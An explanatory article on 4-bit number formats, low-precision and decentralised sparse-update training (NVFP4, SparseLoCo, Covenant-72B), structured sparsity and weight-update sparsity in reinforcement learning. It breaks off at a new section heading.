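The 4-bit floating-point numbers in current chips have one bit for the sign, two for the order of magnitude and one for the digits. They can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Weights are often much smaller than 0.5, so each small block of weights has a shared scale that multiplies its 4-bit numbers.

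The two main versions are MXFP4, an industry standard, and Nvidia's NVFP4. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share a scale that is itself an 8-bit floating-point number, so it can take values between the powers of two. This scale has a limited range, so NVFP4 also applies one 32-bit scale to the whole matrix. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 about 4.5.

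For example, a block might contain 2.25, −0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. Ignoring the scale for the whole matrix, the block's NVFP4 scale is 2.25 ÷ 6 = 0.375, so that the largest number becomes 6. An MXFP4 scale must be a power of two, so 0.375 rounds up to 0.5.

| Original | NVFP4: divided by 0.375 | Rounded | Restored | MXFP4: divided by 0.5 | Rounded | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 6 | 6 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
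| −0.9 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.75 | −1.8 | −2 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | −0.27 | −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

NVFP4 preserves the largest number exactly, while MXFP4 does not use its top value of 6 and rounds the smallest number to zero. MXFP4's sum of squared errors is three times as large. MXFP4's blocks are also twice as long, so one unusually large number reduces the precision of more of the other numbers in its block.

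Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can multiply both formats directly. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the GB200 performs 4-bit multiplications four times as fast as 16-bit ones and twice as fast as 8-bit ones. On the newer GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit.

### Training in four bits

The same report describes how Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4. This was the longest publicly documented 4-bit training run at the time. The team also trained the same model in 8 bits for comparison.

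Training each layer takes three matrix multiplications: one to compute its output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer and one to work out how its weights should change. The team ran all three in 4 bits in most layers, but training broke down when they did this in every layer. They therefore kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in 16 bits, or 16% of the layers that multiply by weight matrices. Attention, the embeddings and the stored copy of the weights also stayed at 16 or 32 bits.

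Removing any one of three further techniques made the training worse:

- Stochastic rounding prevents small corrections from disappearing. If the available values are 0 and 0.5, ordinary rounding always turns 0.1 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 in a fifth of cases, so the average is still 0.1. The team used it only for gradients, since it makes each individual rounding error larger.
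- A Hadamard transform spreads out extreme values by replacing numbers with their sums and differences. The pair (8, 0) becomes (5.7, 5.7), which needs a smaller scale. Applying the same transform to both sides of a multiplication leaves the exact result unchanged.
- Square blocks of 16 by 16 weights make the rounding consistent. The forward pass reads a weight matrix by rows and the backward pass reads it by columns, so with ordinary blocks the same weight could round to two different values.

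The 4-bit model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The benchmark scores hardly differed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better on average in mathematics and about 3 points worse in coding, though the team suspects the coding gap is noise. The team ran these tests in 16 bits, so the scores show the effect of 4-bit training but not of 4-bit inference.

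The report doesn't include the time saved by 4-bit training. If the matrix multiplications take equally long in every layer at 16 bits, running 84% of the layers four times as fast would cut their total time to 0.84 ÷ 4 + 0.16 = 0.37 of the 16-bit time. Training entirely in 8 bits would take 0.5, so the 4-bit run would be only 1.35 times as fast as 8-bit training. Using 8 bits instead of 16 in the sensitive layers, which the team also considers acceptable, would raise this to about 1.7 times.

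Closing even a small gap in loss can take many more training tokens. In a separate test with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit training, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At the same rate, closing a 1.5% gap would take almost 60% more tokens, which would more than cancel a 1.35-fold gain over 8-bit training. This is a rough extrapolation, and the benchmark scores suggest that the gap matters less than the loss alone implies. The team also found that switching to 16 bits for the last part of training removes much of the gap.

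### From 12 billion to 550 billion parameters

Nvidia has since used the method for models it releases. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model pretrained in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that uses 55 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia says this is the largest successful NVFP4 training run it knows of. It kept the final 16 of the model's 108 layers, the attention projections and several other parts at higher precision.

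A second full run in 16 bits would have been extremely expensive, so the team copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This is a more lenient test than the one in 2025, because the 16-bit copies started from weights trained in 4 bits. At the first two points, the gap was still widening when the extra training ended, from about 0.27% to 0.34%. At the third it fell to 0.03%, but training had become unstable by then in both formats. Switching to 16 bits didn't stop the instability, so 4-bit arithmetic probably wasn't the cause.

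Other studies have tried to reduce the gap. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) refined Nvidia's method and lowered the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% in experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods and tested them on larger models. Like Nvidia, they kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits.

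| Model | Training tokens | Gap to 16-bit training, 2025 method | Gap, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | about 1.4% | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | about 1.2% | about 0.8% |

Earlier work had used a similar method to train small models with every layer in 4 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter model, training failed after 300 billion tokens. They found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments with small models can therefore be misleading about 4-bit training, and many of the published methods have little other evidence to support them.

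### Do fewer bits act like fewer parameters?

In 2024 Kumar, Ankner and colleagues proposed a formula for the cost of low precision in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They treated a model with N parameters and P-bit weights as if it were a smaller model at full precision:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

Here γ is a constant found by experiment (unrelated to the average in BitNet's rounding rule). The inputs of each layer and the KV cache have similar factors. If γ were 2.5, 8-bit weights would be worth 96% of full-precision ones, 4-bit weights 80% and ternary weights 47%. A second formula covers models quantised after training. The damage from quantising falls quickly with more bits, but it grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. One explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

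The team fitted these formulas to more than 465 training runs and checked them on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. They concluded that the most efficient precision for training was about 7 to 8 bits. Today's models are hundreds of times larger and train on hundreds of times as many tokens. The block-scaled formats also round more accurately than the simpler formats in the study.

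Some later results fit the first formula. Loss falls more and more slowly as models grow, so losing a fixed share of the parameters should hurt a large model less. The gap shrank from about 1.5% at 12 billion parameters to under 0.4% at 550 billion, although the second test was more lenient. BitNet fits the formula less well. If its 2 billion ternary weights were worth only 0.9 billion ordinary ones, it should have performed about as well as Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, but it scored at least 9 points higher than both. Better training data could explain part of that difference.

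In the first formula, the penalty is also the same however long training lasts. When Agrusa and colleagues trained models with every layer in 4 bits, the gap grew throughout training, and the 8-billion-parameter run failed altogether. *Quartet* (2025), a later study, separates the effect of rounding in the forward pass, which acts like a loss of parameters, from that of systematic errors in the gradients, which act like a loss of training data. This distinction better matches errors that build up over a long run.

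Two results give some support to the formula about quantising finished models. Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on about 12,000 tokens per parameter, and 4-bit rounding lowered its average score by 6 to 8%. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports on a 120-billion-parameter model trained on a little over 200 tokens per parameter. Its NVFP4 version kept 99.62% of the 16-bit accuracy, by the median of 36 benchmarks.

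The result is in the direction the formula predicts, but the comparison isn't a clean test. Nvidia used a better format, left some parts at higher precision, and then trained the quantised model to imitate the original. Much of the model's pretraining had also taken place in 4 bits. Developers can evidently avoid much of the damage that the 2024 formula describes, at least in large models.

### Why data centres use eight and four bits

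An operator's first consideration is accuracy for a given amount of memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights by a factor of about 3.5, with a loss of accuracy that can be less than 1% for a large model. Ternary weights roughly halve the memory again, but reduce accuracy by about 5% by PrismML's own figures. The extra saving may determine whether a model fits on a phone. A data centre can add another chip, and its customers usually want the best answers. The balance may be different for small models, since BitNet was both smaller and better on average than the 4-bit Qwen2.5.

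Ternary weights also don't shrink the KV cache, which accounts for much of the memory traffic when a chip serves many people at once. The table again uses an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, with texts of about 4,000 tokens. It shows the minimum time per step that memory bandwidth allows, counting the 4-bit format as 4.5 bits per weight.

| Weights | 1 user, 16-bit cache | 32 users, 16-bit cache | 32 users, 8-bit cache |
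|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4.9 ms | 9.9 ms | 7.3 ms |
| 4.5 bits | 1.5 ms | 6.5 ms | 3.9 ms |
| 1.58 bits | 0.6 ms | 5.6 ms | 3.0 ms |

Replacing 4-bit weights with ternary ones makes decoding up to 2.4 times as fast for one user, but only 16% faster for 32 users. Storing the cache in 8 bits would make decoding for 32 users about 65% faster. Nvidia quantised both the weights and the caches in Nemotron 3.5 Super, and reports 2.43 times the throughput of the 16-bit version on an interactive task.

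The available chips are also an obstacle. The shortest formats Nvidia lists for Blackwell have 4 bits. BitNet's weights have three possible values, but its inputs have 8 bits, and Ma and colleagues note that GPUs generally have no fast native support for this combination. Their program has to unpack the weights before multiplying, so it reduces only memory traffic. If a GB200 uses its 8-bit circuits for this work, it runs at half the speed it would reach with 4-bit weights and inputs. A ternary model could therefore be slower than a 4-bit one at reading long prompts or serving very large batches, where arithmetic limits speed.

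Some GPUs can run binary image networks, in which both weights and inputs are one bit, on their matrix units. Language models with ternary weights would need different circuits, which add or subtract 8-bit inputs according to those weights. Chip makers have little reason to build such circuits while the best models use other formats, and the lack of chips that run ternary models at full speed discourages developers from training large ones. A company that designs both the chip and the model could get around this, but it would risk committing to one format for several years.

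### How quickly a new format spreads

New formats have taken several years to become common in training, even with support from chip makers. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined 837 notable AI models and identified the training format of 272. The two 16-bit formats, FP16 and bfloat16, each gained early users within two years, reached half of new models after about three and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training might follow.

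Nvidia has moved faster than this. In September 2025 it described 8-bit training as "widely adopted", and nine months later it published a 550-billion-parameter model with 4-bit pretraining. But Nvidia sells the chips that make 4-bit training worthwhile, so it has an unusually strong reason to adopt the format early. Many leading developers no longer publish their training formats, so it is hard to tell how typical Nvidia is. Epoch AI also found that early users of a new format tend to train relatively large models, so a few prominent examples in 2026 don't contradict a projection about the majority in 2028.

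The projection could still fail if many developers go straight from 16-bit to 4-bit training, because 8-bit training might then never become the default. Inference formats can spread faster than training formats because an operator can quantise a finished model without waiting for the next training run.

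## What is saved when a training step sends only part of its update?

Storing weights in fewer bits leaves less data to move for each weight. Developers can also skip some weights entirely, and they call three different ways of doing this "sparse". A network has sparse weights if many of its weights are zero. It has sparse activation if each token uses only some of the weights, even though the rest aren't zero. Training uses sparse updates if each step changes only a few weights, or sends only a few changes to other machines.

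Sparse weights and sparse activation can make a trained network faster, while sparse updates only help with training and delivering new weights. Sending a sparse update usually requires choosing which changes to include, though in reinforcement learning most stored weights may not change from one step to the next.

### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary ("dense") language model uses every weight to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek R1, a small router scores all of a layer's alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

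Marin 535B-A23B, an open model that began training in August 2026, has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). At two operations per weight, a token takes about 46 billion operations, while a dense model of the same size would need 1,070 billion. But a dense model wouldn't need 535 billion weights to be equally good, so the real saving is well below 23-fold. For an earlier Marin model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active, Hall reports a theoretical speed-up of 6.7 times over the team's dense recipe and an actual speed-up of 3.6 times on TPU v4 chips. Part of the difference probably comes from sending tokens between chips that hold different experts.

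The memory requirement doesn't shrink. As Cerebras explains in a guide to these models, the operator can't know in advance which experts a token will need, so all of them have to be loaded. At 16 bits, Marin's weights take 1,070 GB, more than the combined memory of thirteen H100s.

For a single user, the chip reads only the experts that each token uses, so decoding gets faster too. Much of this advantage disappears with larger batches, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts and the router spreads its choices evenly, the chip reads 3% of the experts at each step for one user, about 64% for 32 users and about 96% for 100 users. With 100 users, it uses each expert for only about three tokens per step.

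Sparse activation also makes each token's update sparse. If an expert didn't run for a token, changing the expert's weights wouldn't affect that token's error, so their gradient is zero. The whole training step isn't sparse, however, because a step on a large model often processes millions of tokens, which together use practically every expert.

### Sharing a gradient between machines

To train faster, developers give each of several machines a full copy of the model and a different part of each batch. (For a large model, each "machine" is a group of chips.) Each machine computes a gradient from its examples. The machines then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

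A gradient contains one number for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, that is 2 GB at 16 bits per number, and sending it at 1 gigabit per second takes 16 seconds. Most of the numbers are very small. If a machine sends only the 0.1% with the largest absolute values, it sends a million numbers. Each takes 2 bytes, plus 4 bytes for an index that identifies its weight, so the message is 6 MB and takes about 0.05 seconds to send.

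The message is 333 times smaller, not 1,000 times, because each number is sent with an index that takes up twice as much space. The saving also depends on how many machines take part. Machines that share full gradients can pass partial sums around a ring, so each one receives less than 4 GB however many there are. Short lists are harder to sum this way because each machine picks different weights. In the simplest scheme, each machine downloads all the other machines' lists. With 20 machines, each downloads 114 MB instead of 3.8 GB, or 33 times less.

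Top-k sparsification, which sends only the largest entries of the gradient, doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because a machine has to compute the whole gradient to find them. The method matters most when the connection is slow. Inside a data centre it often gains little, because a 400 Gb/s link can send the full 2 GB gradient in 0.04 seconds, and machines can usually do some of the sending while they compute.

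### Keeping what was not sent

In error feedback, each machine keeps the smaller entries it didn't send and adds them to its next gradient, so a small but steady correction grows until it is large enough to send. If the machines threw these entries away, many weights would hardly ever change.

Take three weights whose gradients are 5, 3 and 2 at every step, and a machine that may send only one entry each time:

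| Step | Gradient plus leftovers | Sent | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 5 for the first weight | 0, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 4 | 6 for the second weight | 5, 0, 4 |
| 3 | 10, 3, 6 | 10 for the first weight | 0, 3, 6 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 8 | 8 for the third weight | 5, 6, 0 |

Over the four steps, the gradients for the three weights add up to 20, 12 and 8. The machine has sent 15, 6 and 8, and still holds 5 for the first weight and 6 for the second. Without error feedback, it would have sent the first weight's entry every time, so the other two weights would never have changed.

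The drawback is that some corrections are applied late. In the table, the third weight receives its first correction at step 4, and part of that correction was computed at step 1, when the other weights had different values. In a real network with a thousandth of the entries sent at each step, some delays are far longer.

*Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, 2017) dealt with the delay by adding four techniques to top-k sparsification. Two concern momentum, the common practice of letting each update carry over part of the previous ones. A third limits unusually large gradients on each machine, and the fourth is a warm-up period at the start of training. *A Hitchhiker's Guide On Distributed Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also describes gradient dropping, an earlier method by Aji that limited the exchange in a similar way.

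Lin concluded that 99.9% of the gradient exchange was redundant. Compression cut the gradient of ResNet-50, an image network, from 97 MB to 0.35 MB, and that of a speech network from 488 MB to 0.74 MB, without losing accuracy. On a 1 Gb/s connection, the ResNet-50 exchange would drop from about 0.8 seconds to 3 milliseconds. But both networks were small, and ResNet-50 has only about 25 million weights. A similar approach did not come close to matching full-gradient training on language models at least 20 times that size until 2025.

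### SparseLoCo

Machines can also reduce traffic by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine trains its own copy for a number of steps and then shares only the total change in its weights, known as the pseudo-gradient. But the pseudo-gradient still has one entry per weight. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest entries of the pseudo-gradient, each rounded to 2 bits.

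In every round, a machine does the following:

1. It copies the shared weights and trains alone for, say, 15 steps.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get the pseudo-gradient, and adds 95% of the leftovers from earlier rounds.
3. It divides the result into chunks of 4,096 entries, selects the largest few in each chunk, rounds them and sends them. The rest become the new leftovers.
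4. It averages the entries from all the machines and applies them to the shared weights.

The team trained a model with 512 million weights on 10 billion tokens, using eight machines. With AdamW, the standard training method, the machines exchanged a full gradient after every step. With DeMo, an earlier method, they also communicated after every step but compressed the gradient. Each total in the table is the size of one machine's message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

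| Method | Share of entries sent | Size of message | Exchanges | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo sent almost 900 times less data and came within 0.01 of the dense loss, which corresponds to a perplexity about 1% higher. Choosing the largest entries was essential, as sending a random 3.12% of the entries gave a loss of 2.98. Rounding to 2 bits had no visible effect, but training failed when values were rounded to 1 bit, with a loss of 4.79.

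SparseLoCo also did better than DiLoCo, even though DiLoCo sends the whole update. Sarfi and colleagues attribute this to momentum. DiLoCo applies momentum to the shared update, and its loss rises from 2.76 to 2.87 without it. In SparseLoCo the leftovers seem to have the same effect, since they carry part of the earlier changes into later rounds. Sending more entries leaves less to carry over, so beyond a certain point it makes the result worse. With a quarter of the entries sent, the loss was 2.77. The momentum effect also explains why adding top-k sparsification to DiLoCo had worked badly, as that version kept the shared momentum in addition to the leftovers.

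The result gets worse with rarer exchanges and more machines. These are the best SparseLoCo losses for the same model, whose dense loss was 2.69:

| Steps between exchanges | 8 machines | 16 machines | 32 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

With 32 machines and 100 steps between exchanges, perplexity is almost 40% higher than with dense training. A developer therefore can't keep adding machines on slow connections and expect to get an equally good model sooner.

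Sending partial updates may raise the loss less in larger models. With 16 machines, 50 steps between exchanges and 6.25% of the entries sent, the loss was 0.13 higher than with dense training for the model with 512 million weights, but 0.02 higher (2.36 against 2.34) for a model with 2 billion. In a small mixture-of-experts model, with 3.12% of the entries sent, the gap was 0.002. These results are encouraging, though two billion weights is still small for a language model.

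SparseLoCo can be combined with other methods of reducing traffic, such as Streaming DiLoCo, which exchanges different parts of the model at different times so that machines can communicate while they compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Streaming DiLoCo reduces bandwidth 100-fold compared with simple data-parallel training, including the effect of 4-bit gradients. When Sarfi and colleagues combined the two methods on a billion-parameter model, the largest single transfer shrank to a third and the loss stayed the same.

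### A 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest finished model trained with sparse updates as of late 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers' machines in different places trained the model with SparseLoCo on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Anyone with the hardware could join, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. A validator checked their work by measuring whether an update reduced the model's loss. It also compared the update's effect on the participant's assigned data with its effect on other data, which helps expose copied work.

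Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent 64 entries from each 4,096-entry chunk of its update. Each entry sent needs 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, so positions make up six sevenths of the message. The 64 entries take 64 × 14 = 896 bits, whereas the full chunk would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per entry. This gives the team's compression ratio of 146, which would be 73 against 16-bit gradients.

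The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs spent about 94.5% of the time computing. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet with DiLoCo, had needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

The connection speeds in the paper are hard to reconcile with the measured 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading a participant's message of about 2 GB would take well over two minutes and downloading 19 such messages another ten, so the GPUs would be busy less than two thirds of the time. If the unit was megabytes, the upload would take 18 seconds and the downloads 75, which is much closer to the measurement. The 12 seconds reported for an 8-billion-parameter model also fit megabytes better. In that case participants needed connections of around 4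 Gb/s, far faster than an ordinary home or office line.

Even at 110 megabytes per second, sharing full gradients would have been impractical. A 16-bit gradient for 72 billion weights is 144 GB, which takes 22 minutes to upload. The participants would have had to upload one after every 40 seconds of computing.

How much quality the compression cost is uncertain, because nobody trained a dense version on the same data. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two models trained in data centres, K2 from the research group LLM360 and Meta's Llama 2 70B:

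| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| Average of all seven tests | 69.6% | 69.3% | 71.3% |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as K2 after training on a fifth fewer tokens, and slightly worse than Llama 2. The data may have mattered more than the training method. The last 14 billion tokens of Covenant-72B's training came from selected material, including instructions, mathematics and code. Sarfi and colleagues list an MMLU score of only 61.1% for the same run, presumably from before that phase.

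In the experiments with 512 million weights, sending 1.56% of the entries, as Covenant-72B did, raised the loss by 0.07 with 16 machines and 15 steps between exchanges, and by 0.23 with 50 steps. Covenant-72B used 30 steps. If this increase shrinks with model size as quickly as it did between 512 million and 2 billion weights, it would be minor at 72 billion, but this is a long extrapolation from one pair of models.

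The run is also small by 2026 standards. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on more than 20 times as many tokens. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024, but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Two other projects claim to have trained larger models over ordinary connections. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained DiLoCoX-107B in July 2025 over 1 Gb/s links, with 357 times less communication than standard methods. It announced a public retraining in March 2026 and promised to release the weights when that is complete. In its own comparison, 0G calls DiLoCoX a training framework and Covenant-72B a working model that people can download. Orion-100B has 100 billion weights but trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, before its developers stopped it to save money. Each of its machines held a few layers, and they compressed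 the intermediate results they passed to each other but not the pseudo-gradients.

Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, fairly criticises SparseLoCo for requiring every participant to hold the entire model, which limits the model's size to what the smallest participant can hold. Eight B200s cost about $50 an hour, which excludes almost everyone, and Cruz also sees diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen participants. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, also object that most decentralised methods train the whole model on every node.

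A mixture-of-experts model could reduce the arithmetic for each participant, but not the memory. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes such a model, with 110 billion weights, about 7.3 billion of them active, for the blockchain network that Covenant-72B used. The weights were still random, so training had not begun.

### Changing only part of a network on one machine

Sparse updates can reduce arithmetic as well as traffic if the program decides early enough what to leave out. *meProp* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2017) does this in the backward pass, where each layer receives one error value for each of its outputs. The method keeps the few largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each output has its own row of weights, so the program can skip the whole row when the value is zero.

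If a layer has 1,000 outputs and the program keeps 40, it computes new values for 4% of the weights. Passing the error further back also takes 4% of the usual work. Sun and colleagues found that changing only 1 to 4% of the weights in each pass was enough to train the networks. Training took no more steps than usual, and accuracy improved, possibly because the networks memorised less of their training data.

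Training as a whole speeds up by much less than 25-fold, because the forward pass stays the same. The backward pass accounts for two of a layer's three similar-sized matrix multiplications. Cutting the work in those two to 4% reduces the total from 3 units to 1.08, so training is at most 2.8 times as fast. Batches make even that harder to reach, because examples that each keep a different set of rows may together need nearly all the rows. The examples in a batch therefore have to share one set.

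Memory is the main obstacle to training on very small devices. Ordinary training stores the inputs that every layer received in the forward pass, because the backward pass needs them. If a layer's weights are frozen, its inputs do not have to be stored for a weight update. If all the early layers are frozen, the backward pass can also stop before it reaches them.

*On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022) applies this to microcontrollers, the small computers inside sensors and household appliances. The system trains image networks with 256 KB of working memory, about 300,000 times less than an H100, and 1 MB of flash storage. It skips computing gradients for less important layers and parts of layers, and a compiler removes the unneeded steps from the program in advance. Because the weights have 8 bits, it also rescales the gradients to keep training stable. The system used less than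 a thousandth of the memory that PyTorch or TensorFlow needs and matched their accuracy on Visual Wake Words, a test of whether a picture contains a person. This lets a device adapt to its own sensor data without sending the data anywhere.

The survey *On-device Training* (2022) uses "sparse update" only to mean training some parameters and freezing the others. SparseLoCo, by contrast, can change any weight and makes a new selection in every round.

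Developers who adapt large language models mostly use a related method called LoRA. It freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices for each large one, and adds their product to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two thin matrices of width 16 contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. The product can change every weight in the large matrix, so the update isn't sparse, but training needs gradients and optimiser memory only for the thin matrices.

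### Why scattered zeros seldom save time

meProp can skip work because its zeros fill entire rows. When zeros are scattered through a matrix, as they are if a developer simply removes the smallest weights, most chips can't take advantage of them. In a TPU's systolic array, a cell holding a zero takes the same cycle as any other. The array could skip a tile only if all 65,536 of its weights were zero. Even if 99% of the weights are zero, a tile will contain about 655 others.

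GPUs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Their ordinary circuits run threads in groups of 32 that all carry out the same instruction. If 90% of the weights are zero and each thread handles one weight, a group can skip its work only 3% of the time. The GPU's matrix units also work on small dense tiles. A program can gather the non-zero weights into a list, but it must then store their positions and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory. With 16-bit weights and 16-bit positions, removing 90% of the weights cuts the storage fivefold instead of tenfold.

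Structured sparsity avoids this by restricting where the zeros may be. Nvidia's matrix units support a pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Suppose four weights are 0, 3, 0 and −2, and the inputs are 5, 1, 4 and 2. The chip stores only 3 and −2 and their positions, selects the second and fourth inputs, and computes 3×1 − 2×2 = −1. Every group of four needs exactly two multiplications, so all the circuits finish at the same time.

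Nvidia's specification sheets list doubled speeds for this pattern, which keeps two of every four weights. It can at most double the arithmetic speed, even if a network could do without 90% of its weights. The limit is lower for memory-bound decode, because the chip must also read the positions of the weights it keeps. Two 16-bit weights and their 2-bit positions take 36 bits, compared with 64 for four ordinary weights, so the chip can read them at most 1.8 times as fast. The developer also has to retrain or adjust the network to recover the accuracy lost by removing half the weights, some of which may have been important.

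Larger blocks suit the hardware better. A mixture-of-experts model skips whole experts, and each expert that runs is an ordinary dense matrix, so it needs no special circuits. Because the router sends different tokens to different experts, the model can keep all its weights while skipping more than 95% of them for any one token.

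## Why does reinforcement learning change so few weights, and what does that save?

In reinforcement learning, a language model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. Most of the weights stored on the inference machines are identical before and after a training step, so a developer can send only the weights that changed without losing anything. Top-k sparsification, by contrast, leaves out most of an update and relies on error feedback to deliver the rest later.

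### Write, score, update, send

In the usual method for training reasoning models, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares attempts at the same problem by taking each one's score, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. If all eight are right, they all count for zero, so the problem provides no training signal.

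Reinforcement learning usually spends most of its time writing attempts, which is inference. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, but the trainer can process all the tokens of an attempt in parallel, while decode has to produce them one at a time. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that generation often limits the speed of the whole system. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that specialised inference software writes attempts up to 12 times faster than general training software. Developers therefore run inference and training in separate programs, often on separate machines.

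The inference machines need the new weights after every step or every few steps, because training can become unstable if the attempts come from a model too far out of date. Sending a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each means transferring 14 GB every time. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a training run spread over several locations in which sending a model with 32 billion weights took 14 minutes per round.

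### What changes over a whole run

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The models' developers had used seven algorithms, including DPO, which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, depending on the model, which the paper summarises as 5 to 30% changed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its original weights after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

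The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and the updates had 99.2 to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. A LoRA update of width 16 has a rank of at most 16, but a sparse update can easily have full rank. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, changing only the diagonal alters 0.02% of the weights but gives the update full rank, 4,096. The high rank therefore shows that the changes are scattered, but is a poor measure of how complicated they are.

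Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the weights that had changed was enough. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, and started again from the original model with all the other weights frozen. The final weights matched those of the fully trained model in 94% of cases with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME, an algorithm that also scores the steps of an answer. The average test score rose from 40.3 to 41.9 with DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 with PRIME. This procedure doesn't save any training, because the developer must first complete the normal run to find out which weights change.

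Reinforcement learning changes a partly predictable set of weights. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. These results suggest that a pretrained model already contains a particular subnetwork that reinforcement learning adjusts.

### Familiar text or rounding?

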